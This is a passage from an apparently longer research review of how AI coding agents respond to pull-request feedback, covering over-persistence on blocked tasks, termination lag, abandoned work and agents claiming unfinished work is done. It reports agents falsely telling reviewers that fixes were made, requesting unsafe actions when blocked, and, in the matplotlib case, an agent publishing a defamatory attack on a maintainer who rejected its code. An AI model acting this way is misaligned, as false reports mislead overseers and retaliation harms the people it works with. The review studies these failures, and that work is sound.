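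Neither the number of commits nor changes to test files had a significant association with merging once the other factors were taken into account. The result for commits makes sense, because extra commits could be useful corrections or repeated misreadings of the same comment.

Receiving at least one review had the strongest association with a merge, but this doesn't show that the feedback led to the merge. GitHub records an approval as a review, and people usually merge what they have just approved. Reviewers also choose which pull requests to review. Some reviewers are the agent's own operators. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites research in which people often steered the agent in the thread instead of reviewing its work independently. Among reviewed pull requests, those that had waited longer for a review were more likely to be merged, but this doesn't show that slower reviews make a merge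 more likely.

Ehsani and colleagues found that unmerged agent pull requests had very slightly more review comments than merged ones. A long thread may mean that the reviewer is interested in the change, or that the agent keeps getting it wrong.

### Why 30 out of 32 is not a success rate

Nachuma and Zibran also read 60 pull requests, 30 merged and 30 unmerged, and gave each one a main reason for its outcome. They put 32 in a category called "actionable review loop", in which the reviewer gave concrete feedback and the agent responded with targeted revisions. Of these, 30 were merged.

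The 94% success rate for agents that got concrete feedback depends on how many merged and unmerged cases the researchers chose to include, so it is not an estimate of how often agents succeed in general. If the researchers had read 90 unmerged pull requests and found review loops at the same rate, they would have had six unmerged loops instead of two, and the success rate would have been 30 out of 36, or 83%.

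A bigger problem is that the review-loop category includes every merged pull request, while the other categories are all reasons for failure, such as an incomplete solution or a disagreement about design. Each case gets only one main reason, so if an agent misunderstands a reviewer's concrete feedback and leaves the solution incomplete, the pull request could count as an incomplete solution rather than a failed review loop. The review-loop category would then contain mostly successes because of how the researchers defined it.

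The merged cases are also unusual. Only 22% of the accepted pull requests in Cynthia and colleagues' data had review comments, so 30 chosen at random would almost certainly include many without a review loop. The 60 cases describe how reviews go well or badly, but to estimate a success rate, researchers would have to start with pull requests that had just received concrete feedback, before anyone knew the outcome, and follow them all.

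### More rounds on agents' code

Zhong and colleagues compared 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. Each conversation is a thread about a particular piece of code. People started 116,874 of them on human-written code and 6,519 on agent-written code, and AI reviewers started the rest.

Conversations about agents' code were 11.8% longer than those about human-written code, which averaged 1.76 comments. That is about one extra comment for every five conversations. Part of the increase may be harmless, since an agent that replies "I'll fix that" adds a comment even if it understood the feedback.

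Other conversations were long because the agent misled the reviewer. In the agoric-sdk project, a reviewer asked an agent to move some changes into a separate pull request. The agent offered to do so, but when the reviewer asked where the new pull request was, it said it could not create one. After 16 turns, the reviewer wished the agent would say so "before you offer to do something that you cannot do".

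On human-written code, 47.6% of conversations ended with a related change after the opening human comments, without any exchange with an AI agent, compared with 17.5% on agent-written code. But about two thirds of the conversations on agent-written code continued past the opening comments, and some of those led to changes, so 17.5% is not the share of comments that agents acted on. A change also counted only if the project merged it. If an agent fixed everything the reviewer asked for but the maintainer closed the pull request without merging it, the conversation counted as having no related change.

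The comparison also identifies agents by account name, so the agent group covers mainly products with their own bot accounts. The 11.8% is therefore a reasonable estimate of extra discussion with those bots, but it doesn't measure how often agents misunderstand review feedback.

### Why a resolved thread does not mean repaired code

Agents sometimes report work that is not in the code. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 23,247 agent pull requests in which this was the most common mismatch between description and code. That study covered descriptions of whole pull requests, but agents can make the same mistake in replies to reviewers. In one of the rejected pull requests that Ehsani and colleagues read, a reviewer commented angrily on Devin's claim to have "deleted 200 lines".

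GitHub's "resolved" and "outdated" labels don't show whether a reviewer's concern was fixed. A person can mark a thread as resolved without changing anything, and GitHub labels a comment "outdated" when the lines it refers to change, even if the change doesn't fix the problem. Alenezi illustrates this with a function, `parse_quantity`, that should reject zero and negative numbers but, as a reviewer points out, accepts −3.

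| Next change to the code | Comment outdated? | Is −3 rejected? | Is the concern fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reformats the line | yes | no | no |
| It rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero | yes | yes | no |
| It moves the check to a helper that also rejects zero | yes | yes | yes |
| A later edit to the helper lets zero through again | yes | yes | no |

The comment is outdated from the start, and the reviewer's example works from the second change onwards. Neither the comment's outdated status nor the working example shows that the concern is fixed only after the third change, or that the problem later comes back.

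Alenezi then simulated 441 review concerns in small Python programs. When a concern was still present, a rule that treated outdated comments as resolved was wrong 72.9% of the time. Alenezi deliberately included partial repairs and relapses in these artificial histories, so the figure is not an estimate of how often code on GitHub remains unrepaired when a comment is marked outdated.

A review thread's resolved status can also misrepresent whether the problem was fixed. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) describes developers who applied an AI reviewer's suggestion and reported the fix in the thread or asked for another review. A count of resolved threads would miss these fixes unless somebody also marked the threads as resolved. Other developers promised to deal with the problem in a later pull request, so closing the thread would not mean they had fixed it.

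Better evidence would be a test that fails on the code the reviewer saw and passes on the current version. It should cover the whole concern, including zero in this example, and somebody should rerun it whenever the code it depends on changes. In Alenezi's simulation, a procedure of this kind wrongly reported a repair in only 11% to 13% of cases where the concern was still present. A test written from a short comment can still miss part of what the reviewer meant.

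An ordinary test would not show whether the agent had resolved the comment about the date helper, because the program gives the same results with or without the duplicate code. The maintainer would need to see that both functions call `split_date`, that the agent has removed its own version, and that the existing tests still pass.

The record of an agent's run could supply some of this evidence. Estes and colleagues propose a short summary for reviewers that lists the checks the agent ran after its last edit, their results, and whether each check was one of the project's own tests or a script the agent wrote. Each item would link to the step in the record that supports it. They have not yet tested whether such summaries help reviewers catch false claims.

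### Why rejection studies rarely find misunderstandings

Ehsani and colleagues attributed nine of the 600 rejected pull requests they studied (1.5%) mainly to ignored or misunderstood instructions. That seems low, given how bitterly some maintainers complain.

Of these pull requests, 228 closed without a review, so the agents had no feedback to misunderstand. The annotators could not read another 38. The nine cases are 2.7% of the remaining 334.

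The researchers' categories may also undercount misread feedback. The relevant category covered failures to follow explicit instructions, so an agent that missed the point of "Don't we already have a helper for this?" might not qualify. If an agent misread a comment and its next commit broke the tests, the rejection could count as a test failure. Even if misread feedback caused every incorrect or incomplete implementation in the sample, the total would be 43 of 600, or 7%. Adding all the failed builds and tests would raise it to 24%, which is far too high as an estimate but shows how many cases could have been counted under other categories.

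Reviewers often don't explain what went wrong. Qi and colleagues found no stated reason in 61% of 480 threads about rejected performance fixes. A maintainer who has already explained something twice may simply close the pull request.

Samples of rejected pull requests also leave out every misunderstanding that somebody repaired. A maintainer tired of explaining can correct the code and merge it, as reviewers did with some of Copilot's work in Peralta and colleagues' sample. Other mistakes surface only after the merge. *Who Finishes the Job?* found that 4.5% of merged agent pull requests needed a confirmed fix within 30 days, and that the odds of needing one were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects. Some of those fixes may correct a misread comment, but probably most concern bugs that no reviewer had mentioned.

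Maintainers can reject a pull request even when the agent responds well to feedback. Qi and colleagues describe a thread in which a reviewer asked Copilot how much time its new cache would really save. Copilot conceded that the gains were "much smaller than initially described", and the pull request closed within four hours of opening. The agent understood the question and answered it honestly, which gave the maintainers a good reason to reject the change.

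The 1.5% is therefore a poor guide to how often agents misread feedback. The experiments suggest that agents usually fix a problem when someone states it precisely, and that their more common mistake is misjudging how far the fix should extend. Researchers could measure misreadings directly by sampling review comments instead of rejected pull requests. For each comment that reached the agent, they would record what the reviewer wanted, whether the next version of the code provided it, and whether the agent's reply was true.

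## Continuing when the work should stop

Suppose the date-parser agent has switched to `split_date` and now tries to run the tests. The tests need a missing package, and installing it fails because the environment has no internet access. When a second attempt ends with the same network error, the agent has good evidence that only its operator can fix the problem. If it spends the next 60 steps looking for another way to get the package, it is over-persisting.

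Over-persistence means continuing after the available evidence shows that the agent should stop or hand the work over. Time spent isn't enough to identify it. An agent can reasonably spend 70 steps on a rare bug if it keeps learning something, while a third identical installation attempt may be pointless even if only two minutes have passed.

A run can also be beyond rescue before the agent can tell. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed command-line runs by seven models from 2025. Half of the runs had reached their decisive error by step 7 and the point of no recovery by about step 12, but it was about step 16 before half had shown any visible sign of trouble. An agent still working at step 14 of such a run may be wasting effort, but it isn't over-persisting if it has seen no reason to stop.

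| Situation | Evidence in the date-parser case | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| The task is blocked | Both installation attempts ended with the same network error. | Save the change, state that it is untested and ask the operator for the package. |
| The task is finished | `day_first` works, the tests pass and the changelog entry is in place. | Request a review. |
| A person has refused the change | A maintainer closed the pull request and explained that the library does not want the feature. | Leave it closed and tell the operator. |

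### How ImpasseBench tests blocked tasks

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, built a benchmark called ImpasseBench from 102 repair tasks in ten Python projects. An agent could solve every task in a normal environment. The researchers then introduced one of twelve blockers, which call for different responses:

| Problem | Blockers | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Progress needs outside help | Read-only file system; no space to write; source code the agent cannot read; source code it cannot change; a missing package; an environment that stops responding early | Try the permitted remedies, then ask for help |
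| The agent can edit but not test | Unreadable test files; a damaged Python installation; an environment that stops responding after an edit | Save the change and state that it is untested |
| The fault is temporary | One failed Git command; two failed calls to the environment | Try again |
| The reported bug is already gone | The code already works | Report that no change is needed |

Chen and colleagues wrote a card for each blocker to decide when an agent has seen enough evidence of it. The card, which the agent never sees, lists the evidence required, and a program checks the agent's commands and their output against that list. For a read-only file system, one error message that names the problem is enough. For a missing package, the agent must have seen the import fail and tried to install or download the package. For an environment that stops responding, the agent must have seen three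 calls fail in a row, because the temporary version of that fault clears after two.

This evidence point doesn't prove that the agent could not have finished. In a separate experiment with different tasks, agents with a missing package still solved at least 46 of 100 tasks without outside help, so a missing package is a doubtful reason to stop. Missing packages account for only about 6% of the runs in the group that needs outside help, so they hardly affect the main result.

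Eight models attempted the tasks with a limit of 80 steps, once with basic tools and once with an added tool for requesting help. Excluding failures of the test system left 19,371 runs. Even with the basic tools, an agent could stop honestly by ending its run and marking the work as unverified.

When outside help was needed, 98.6% of the runs with basic tools gathered enough evidence, at about step 7.5 on average. The agents then made about 39 more tool calls, and 33.5% of the runs used up the whole budget even though the agent already had the evidence.

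The average hides a sharp division between models:

| Model | Budget used up, basic tools | Budget used up, with the help tool | Runs in which the agent requested help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 26% | 69% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87% | 14% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49% | 12% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | under 1% | 94% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | under 1% | under 1% | 49% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | under 1% | 0% | 20% |
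| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% | 0% | 94% |

The 33.5% therefore depends heavily on which eight models the researchers chose. With a different mix, it could have been close to zero or close to 90%.

Agents also persisted in different ways. When the environment stopped responding early, 79% of Kimi's later calls exactly repeated one it had already made after the evidence point. Claude Haiku kept changing its commands, so only 6% of its later calls were such repeats. A harness could easily detect Kimi's repetition, but detecting Claude Haiku's persistence would require judging whether its new commands had any chance of working.

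In 3.8% of the runs that needed outside help, the agent requested at least one action the researchers had classed as unsafe, counting requests that the environment refused. The rate was 18% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and zero for both Qwen models. All the unsafe requests came after the evidence point. This fits the idea that agents turn to unsafe actions when ordinary repairs fail, but the evidence point usually came less than a tenth of the way into the budget, so agents had little time to make an unsafe request before it.

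### What changes when the agent can ask for help

The added tool, `escalate_to_human`, ends the run and files a ticket. The agent has to describe the blocker, give evidence for it, list what it tried, request specific help and explain when work could resume. Chen and colleagues also instructed agents to use the tool for lasting problems they could not fix themselves, so the results measure the combined effect of the tool and the instruction.

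In pairs of runs where the agent gathered enough evidence both with and without the tool, the share of runs that exhausted their budget was 34.0% without the tool and 6.7% with it. The average number of calls after the agent had enough evidence fell from 39 to 17.5, and the share of runs with an unsafe request after that point fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. Shorter runs leave less time for unsafe requests, so the last result doesn't show that agents made safer choices at each step.

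Many agents still stopped late. In one task, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in code it could not change. Without the tool, it used up its budget; with the tool, it asked for help at step 43, after 30 further calls. Across all models, fewer than half the runs with the tool ended within ten steps of the evidence point.

The tool also led to some premature handoffs. When the environment failed twice and then recovered, agents handed over in 10 of 816 runs without writing any code. Nine of those runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on temporary faults fell from 70% to 64%. Terra handed over in 9 of the 15 runs where its file editor was the first tool to fail, and in none of the 87 where a command failed first. In 14 other runs, Terra or Kimi continued after the same editor failure. All 14 produced a change, and eight passed the tests. On a pull request, a handoff like Terra's could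 delay the work by a day over a problem that the agent could have fixed by trying again.

Some models rarely use the tool. Qwen3-Coder 30B requested help in only a fifth of the runs where it was needed, so Chen and colleagues tried changing the harness instead. They added a monitor that tracks error messages and failed remedies. When it detects a recognisable pattern, such as a refused edit to another user's file and a refused attempt to change the file's permissions, it adds a reminder to the agent's context. The reminder lists the evidence, includes a partly completed ticket and prompts the agent to consider what work is still possible.

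The researchers tested the monitor on 102 new tasks with five blockers. If the agent asked for help, a script removed the blocker and let the agent continue. With the monitor, the agent asked for help in 42.5% of runs, up from 16%, and solved 21.8% of tasks, up from 7.6%. On tasks without a blocker, the success rate barely changed.

All of that gain came from the four blockers involving files or disk space, where solved tasks rose from 7 to 85 out of 408. When the environment stopped responding, solved tasks fell from 32 to 26 out of 102. The monitor sends no reminder in that case, because repeated connection errors don't show whether an outage will last. The script removed each blocker immediately, whereas an operator might not see the request until the next day.

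### Whether the handoff report is useful

A person who receives a ticket needs to know what the agent has already done as well as what stopped it. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra rate 3,149 tickets without being shown which model had written each one. It rated 74% as giving the reader enough information to act on and the rest as needing clarification.

Almost every ticket fully described the blocker and the help the agent wanted. The most common gap was the agent's progress, which was partly or wholly unclear in 36% of the tickets. In the date-parser case, an agent writing such a ticket would request the missing package without mentioning that `parse_date` already uses the helper and `parse_datetime` does not. The operator could install the package and restart the agent, but anyone finishing the change by hand would first have to read the code.

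Models that often asked for help did not always write good tickets. Kimi requested help in 82% of the runs that needed it, but only 53% of its tickets were good enough. Qwen3-Coder 30B rarely asked, but 87% of its tickets were good enough. GPT-5.6 Terra rated the tickets and gave its own the highest score, 92%. A model may favour its own style even when the author isn't identified. Terra was also given only the task and the ticket, so it could not check whether the agent had done the work it described.

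### Working on after a correct fix

An agent can also continue when nothing is left to do. *Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) measured how long agents keep working after producing a correct fix. The researchers saved the code after every step of a run and later ran the benchmark's official tests on each version. The agents never saw those tests or their results.

The termination lag is the number of steps an agent takes after its code first passes the tests. Dividing it by the total number of steps gives the share of the run that came after the fix. Suppose the date-parser agent adds a correct `day_first` argument at step 20, then reruns the tests, reads the files that call `parse_date` and stops at step 32. Its lag is 32 − 20 = 12 steps, or 37.5% of the run.

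The main tests used two open models, Qwen3-Coder and Laguna-XS.2, on Python tasks and on tasks in nine programming languages. In successful runs, the models took a median of 35% to 60% of their steps after they first had a correct version, depending on the model and the tasks. The median shares were similar for two newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, but their runs were short. They took a median of 10 and 6 steps, respectively, after the first correct version, so stopping sooner would have saved fewer steps.

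Agents spent 48% to 63% of the later steps on checks, such as running or writing tests, and another 15% to 29% on reading code. They seldom edited the source again, except for Seed-OSS, an open model working on harder tasks. In 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct fix, the agent broke it with later edits and submitted the faulty version.

The natural objection is that an agent can't see the hidden tests, so it doesn't know at step F that it has finished. Cim and colleagues accept that some checking is necessary. Their own figures show what could happen if agents stopped at their first edit instead:

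| Model and tasks | First edit already correct | Correct at the end of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Python | 82% | 99% |
| Qwen3-Coder, nine languages | 66% | 92% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Python | 70% | 95% |
| Laguna-XS.2, nine languages | 48% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Python | 80% | 96% |
| Seed-OSS, harder tasks | 38% | 96% |

Both columns cover only runs that reached a correct fix at some point. The comparison is a little unfair to early stopping, because a first edit may be only part of a change the agent had already planned. Still, continuing past the first edit fixed many more runs than it broke. The 35% to 60% is therefore the most a perfect stopping rule could save, and an agent would have to see the hidden tests to apply one.

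Some steps after step F may also be useful to a maintainer even though they can't improve the benchmark result. Writing a new test or checking other callers adds to the agent's termination lag, but many projects require that work. To measure over-persistence on finished tasks, researchers would have to start counting when the agent itself had enough evidence to stop, as ImpasseBench does for blocked tasks.

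In one ImpasseBench condition, the reported bug is already gone, so agents should check the behaviour, report the mismatch and leave the code alone. They did so in only 10.7% of runs with the basic tools, and the help tool made almost no difference. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave the right response, although Sol never used up its budget on blocked tasks. Qwen3-Coder 30B did best, at 30%. The scoring is strict, since any submitted change counts as wrong, perhaps even a harmless new test. But a maintainer still has to review any "fix" for a bug that no longer exists.

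### When a person has said no

An agent may have good reason to try again after its pull request is closed. If a maintainer closed it because it had no tests, a new version with tests may be welcome. If a bot closed it for inactivity, nobody has judged the change. But if the maintainer has explained that the project doesn't want the feature, an agent that submits the same code again under a new title is continuing work that should stop.

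Agents should also know when to stop arguing. Suppose a maintainer closes the `day_first` pull request because they believe it changes the default. The agent can reasonably reply once to point out that existing calls give the same results. If the maintainer answers that they don't want another parameter even if the default stays the same, a second reply only takes up more of their time.

Sometimes nobody refuses the change, but the revisions don't converge. A thread that goes from four unresolved concerns to two and then to one is making progress, even if it takes many rounds. If each fix breaks something else and three concerns are still open after every round, another attempt by the same agent is unlikely to help. The agent would do better to list the open concerns and hand the work to its operator.

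Nobody seems to have published a count of how often agents resubmit refused changes, argue after a closure or get stuck in revisions. Studies of rejected pull requests usually classify each one separately, so a resubmission would appear as one more rejection or as a duplicate. Some of the 142 duplicates Ehsani and colleagues found may be resubmissions. Researchers could find likely resubmissions by comparing each closed pull request with later ones from the same account to the same project.

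### The matplotlib case

The best-documented example of an agent arguing after a refusal is the February 2026 matplotlib case that Sabău mentions. The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model act on its own from a person's computer. It had chosen an issue about replacing one function with faster alternatives. According to the agent's blog post *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), it used a script to replace all 52 uses of the function in 20 files. The first version failed CI because the replacements handled some arrays differently.

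The maintainer who closed the pull request describes what happened in four posts (Shambaugh, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*). Matplotlib requires a person to be involved in any new code and to show that they understand it. The agent had also picked a "good first issue" meant for newcomers, which Shambaugh had spent longer describing than he would have spent fixing. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and depended too much on the machine running the code, so they would not have merged the change from anyone.

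As Willison (2026) also describes, the agent responded to the closure with a link to a blog post about the maintainer, Shambaugh. It named him, accused him of prejudice and insecurity, and speculated about his motives. The agent had researched his contributions and personal information, and Shambaugh found that the post presented invented details as fact. In a second post, the agent concluded that agents should fight back. It later apologised in the thread and on its blog, but continued to send changes to other projects.

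The agent had clearly received the refusal, because its post gave the reason for the closure. It publicly pressured the person who had made the decision, when it could have asked the maintainers to reconsider or told its operator that the project wanted a person involved.

The operator came forward anonymously later that month and called the project a "social experiment", as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports. In the statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator admits to supervising the agent very little. The agent's task was to find and fix bugs in scientific software, open pull requests, respond to comments and write a blog. When it reported a comment, the operator usually replied something like "you respond, dont ask me".

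The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and recalls telling the agent afterwards only to "act more professional". One sentence of the statement says the operator did tell the agent how to respond, but "did" is probably a slip for "did not", since the rest of the passage denies it. The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

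The agent's personality file, which the operator also published, included instructions not to stand down when right and to push back when necessary. The agent could edit this file, and the operator claims not to know when those lines appeared, so it is unclear whether the operator or the agent wrote them.

There is fairly good evidence that software wrote and published the attack. Shambaugh found that the account was active day and night for 59 hours, and that the attack appeared eight hours in. The long posts also came out faster than a person could have researched and written them. But the operator could still have prompted the agent at any time, remains anonymous, and has not released logs that would settle the question.

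Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a person was posing as an agent. These are one person's estimates, and he was the target of the attack. Even if the agent acted without direction, the operator bears much of the responsibility. Telling an agent to respond without asking leaves it with nobody to hand the problem to, which is the opposite of what ImpasseBench's help tool does.

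This single case became famous because it was so extreme. It shows that an agent's reaction to a refusal can harm a maintainer, but not how often that happens.

### Whether training explains over-persistence

Chen and colleagues attribute over-persistence to training that rewards agents for completing tasks. They ran no training experiment, so this explanation remains untested. *A First Look* gave the same explanation for agents that kept working on banned contributions.

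The effect of the help tool gives some support to the explanation based on training, because agents stopped much sooner once they had a tool and an instruction that made an unfinished task an acceptable result. But the basic tools included only one way to end a run, `task_complete`, and an agent might avoid using it simply because the task wasn't complete. In that case, the help tool would make agents stop sooner regardless of what their training had rewarded.

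The differences between models are harder to explain by rewards for completion. All eight were presumably trained to complete coding tasks, yet the share of blocked runs in which they used up their budget ranged from 0% to 90%. General ability doesn't explain the range either. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the most tasks in a normal environment and Qwen3-Coder 30B the fewest, and both almost always stopped before using up their budget. Rewards for completion may contribute, but something else in how companies train or configure their models must matter a great deal.

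A reward that depends only on the final result, with no penalty for extra steps, could explain both why agents keep retrying blocked tasks and why they keep checking finished ones. A desire to finish doesn't explain the second pattern, termination lag, because those agents had already finished. Researchers could test the reward explanation by training copies of one model on the same tasks, with and without a penalty for each step, and by rewarding some copies for a correct handoff. The tasks would have to include temporary faults, or a copy that always asked for help would score well.

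The matplotlib case can't help decide between these explanations. The operator switched between models from several companies, so outsiders don't know which one wrote the attack. The instruction not to stand down could also have made even a model with no particular tendency to persist behave this way.

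## Abandoning work or reporting it finished when it is not

Suppose a maintainer looks at the date-parser pull request again and comments, "`parse_datetime` still has its own copy of this code. Please use `split_date` there too." The agent might abandon the work, so that three weeks later nobody has replied and the branch has not changed. Or it might reply within ten minutes that both functions now use the helper, although `parse_datetime` still has the copy. The maintainer can tell from the silence that the work is unfinished, but the false reply may lead them to merge the change.

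An agent abandons a pull request when it receives feedback and neither responds nor completes the change. The many pull requests in Ehsani and colleagues' sample that no person reviewed don't count as abandoned, because there was no feedback to answer.

### Who abandons a pull request

A person who stops replying has lost interest, run out of time or forgotten. A coding agent runs only when someone or something starts it, so these explanations usually don't apply. When an agent doesn't reply to a maintainer's comment, there could be at least four causes, including the provider (the company that runs the agent as a service).

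| Where the work stopped | What happened after the comment | What the pull request shows |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A session started with the comment, but the agent ended it without changing `parse_datetime` or explaining why. | No reply and no commit |
| Operator | The comment did not start the agent, and the operator never passed it on. | No reply and no commit |
| Provider | The session crashed, or the operator's account had run out of requests. | Sometimes an error message, otherwise nothing |
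| Reviewer | The agent corrected `parse_datetime` and asked for another review, but nobody looked. | A commit after the last comment |

Without the session logs, a researcher usually can't tell an agent that ignored the comment from an operator who walked away.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the person who started the agent is most often the only one who reviews its pull request. If that person loses interest, activity on the pull request stops, but no maintainer is left waiting for an answer.

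### How often feedback goes unanswered

Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, measured abandonment in AIDev's popular projects. They call a pull request "ghosted" if a person gave feedback, no commit followed for more than 14 days, and the pull request closed without a merge. Of 2,364 rejected pull requests with human feedback, 3.8%, or about 90, were ghosted. The rate was 0.9% for Devin, 2.3% for Copilot, 3.1% for Claude Code and 10.0% for Codex.

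The differences between agents may reflect harnesses and operators more than models. Devin closes its own pull requests after seven days without activity. If a pull request has to stay open for the full 14 days to count, many of Devin's silent ones would close too early. However, Dao and colleagues found similar results with any limit between 7 and 30 days, so this may not explain the whole gap. Codex needs a new request for each round of changes, so its 10% may be largely due to operators who never made that request.

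Dao and colleagues write that agents "frequently fail" at iterative refinement and ghost reviewers who give subjective feedback, but by their own definition, ghosting occurred in fewer than one in 25 rejected pull requests with feedback. One of their summaries gives the rate as 10%, which is the figure for Codex alone. Including merged pull requests that had received feedback would lower the overall rate further.

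On the other hand, the definition leaves out pull requests that are still open, as Dao and colleagues acknowledge. Many Copilot pull requests were still open when the data ended, and some of them were probably waiting for a reply that never came. The true rate at which agents leave feedback unanswered could therefore be higher or lower than 3.8%.

Dao and colleagues found that the strongest predictor of abandonment was a large change to several files without a plan. They counted a pull request as having a plan if its description contained text such as "plan:" or "steps:". A stated plan might help because a reviewer can correct the approach before reading the code. But operators may also ask for plans mainly on tasks they intend to follow closely, and each product has its own style of description, so the presence of a plan may partly reflect which agent wrote the description. These explanations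 are hard to separate with only about 90 cases.

Most of the paper is instead about predicting which pull requests will take the most reviewing. The researchers trained a model to pick out the fifth with the most reviews and comments, using only what is known when a pull request opens, such as its size and the types of file it changes. Given one heavily reviewed pull request and one other, the model ranked the heavily reviewed one higher 96% of the time on later pull requests and 83% of the time in repositories it had not seen. The fifth it ranked highest included 69% of the heavily reviewed pull requests. The model is less useful for predicting abandonment, because the heavily reviewed pull requests it missed included small, harmless-looking changes that stalled after feedback.

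### Inactivity, crashes and rate limits

*Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* gives a better idea of the provider's role. The researchers read 306 rejected bug fixes by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code, drawn at random from 1,497. They excluded Codex because they could not establish what it had contributed to each fix.

| Reason for closing | Pull requests | Share |
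|---|---|---|
| Inactivity | 53 | 17.3% |
| Agent crashed, was unreachable or produced faulty output | 23 | 7.5% |
| Failed builds or tests | 21 | 6.9% |
| Another pull request replaced it | 18 | 5.9% |
| Incorrect or incomplete fix | 17 | 5.6% |
| Rate limit | 3 | 1.0% |
| Other reasons | 20 | 6.5% |
| No clear reason | 151 | 49.3% |

Crashes and rate limits together account for 26 rejections, more than incorrect fixes do. One developer closed a pull request after reporting that Devin was unreachable and that its session might have died. In another pull request, Copilot had reached the maximum number of requests. However, the researchers also put every pull request without commits in this group, and those can also result from an operator cancelling a run. Two annotators labelled the sample and disagreed on 93 of the 306 cases, so the smaller counts are rough.

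Inactivity means that an automatic rule closed the pull request after a quiet period. The label doesn't show who should have acted next, and how often it appears depends heavily on whether such a rule exists. In Nakashima and colleagues' sample, 35 of the 41 agent pull requests closed for inactivity were Devin's. The other four agents had six such cases among 436 rejections (1.4%), while human developers had three among 109 (2.8%). Without an automatic rule, a neglected pull request usually stays open, so studies of rejections don't count it.

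The same problem affects other counts. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) attributed 12.3% of rejections to inactivity and found no explanation for another 38.8%. Russo points out that bots or stale-branch rules sometimes close pull requests, and that the records don't show which closures were automatic.

### Why people abandon pull requests

Human contributors also leave work unfinished, often because of the reviewer. In *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?*, Rahman, Akter and colleagues (2026) collected 14,234 stalled pull requests from 19 popular projects, about 1.2% of those projects' pull requests. All 19 projects use a stale bot, which typically labels a pull request as stale after 60 days without activity and closes it a week later.

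The researchers read 1,500 discussion threads and assigned each thread one main reason for stalling. The author had stopped responding in 15.4% of them, and the reviewer in 14.9%. In another 11.9%, the reviewer had begun a review but never gave feedback the author could act on. Including the few cases where someone was away, reviewers were responsible for about 28% of the stalls and authors for about 16%. In a further 17.8%, the author and the reviewer had hardly communicated.

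In 1,452 threads of comments on particular lines of code, 22% of the stalls came from technical problems such as failing tests, missing packages or incompatible versions. In 14%, the author had dealt with every concern, and the pull request was only waiting for final approval.

Rahman and colleagues also summarise two earlier studies of abandoned pull requests. In one, most contributors left without explaining why. Common reasons for abandonment across the two studies included a lack of time or interest, slow reviewers, difficulty with the requested changes and CI failures.

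These results don't give a human rate comparable to the 3.8%, because the waiting periods differ and Rahman and colleagues did not restrict their sample to rejected pull requests with feedback. They do show that silence is weak evidence against the author. An agent's operator can also lose interest or go on holiday. An operator who spent two minutes writing a request may give up more easily than a contributor who spent a weekend on the code, though this is a guess.

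### Stopping early and claiming success

An agent that is running and has time left can still stop before the work is done. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) tested this in *Multi-Step SWE* with 69 long tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests on one codebase. In one task, the agent builds an interpreter for the programming language Lua and then updates it through successive versions of the language. For each request, the agent has two to four hours and starts from the code it left after the previous one. A request counts as completed only if the code passes every check, most of which the agent can't see.

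Nine models attempted each task four times. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 57% of its steps and completing every step in 18.5% of its attempts. Running out of time explains few of the failures. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit, and for six of the nine models, the median failed step ended with more than an hour left.

Zeng and colleagues labelled 2,157 of the agents' final reports to find out why they had stopped.

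| How the agent ended a failed step | Share of failed steps |
|---|---|
| Reported the step as complete and mentioned no gap | 52% |
| Named failing checks or missing features, but stopped anyway | 26% |
| Gave no final report | 19% |
| Gave the time limit as the reason | 3% |

An agent's report of success was only weak evidence that a step had succeeded. When an agent reported a step as complete and mentioned no gap, the step had failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. Such reports from Claude Opus 5.5 were wrong 26% of the time, and those from Grok 4.7 were wrong 82% of the time. Opus also named specific gaps in 68% of its failed steps, while no model outside the Claude family did so in more than 37%.

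Many of these wrong reports may have been honest mistakes. One failed check is enough to fail a step, and an agent that has passed every test it can see may have no sign of a defect. In a web page layout task, Claude Fable 5.1 sized floating elements incorrectly but still passed all the public tests, because only two of them covered floating elements, compared with 22 of the hidden tests. Tests that an agent writes itself don't help much either, because they repeat its misreading of the specification. Agents that passed the same steps had more often compared their results with an independent source, such as the original program.

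In other cases, the agent had seen the defect and explained it away. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found that its program returned "not a number" where the documentation required zero. It accepted the result because the previous release did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. Qwen 3.8 Max reversed two arguments in a mail command to match a test it had written, even though the standard in its workspace required the original order. Zeng and colleagues report many such failures but don't give a count.

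On ImpasseBench's blocked tasks, some agents had the opposite problem and kept working long after they should have stopped. The two results are compatible because a blocked agent keeps getting error messages, while an agent in *Multi-Step SWE* often sees its tests pass. Both need to judge whether the task is done, or whether it can be done at all, and they can't determine that from the last error or the last passing test alone.

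### Halting to wait for the user

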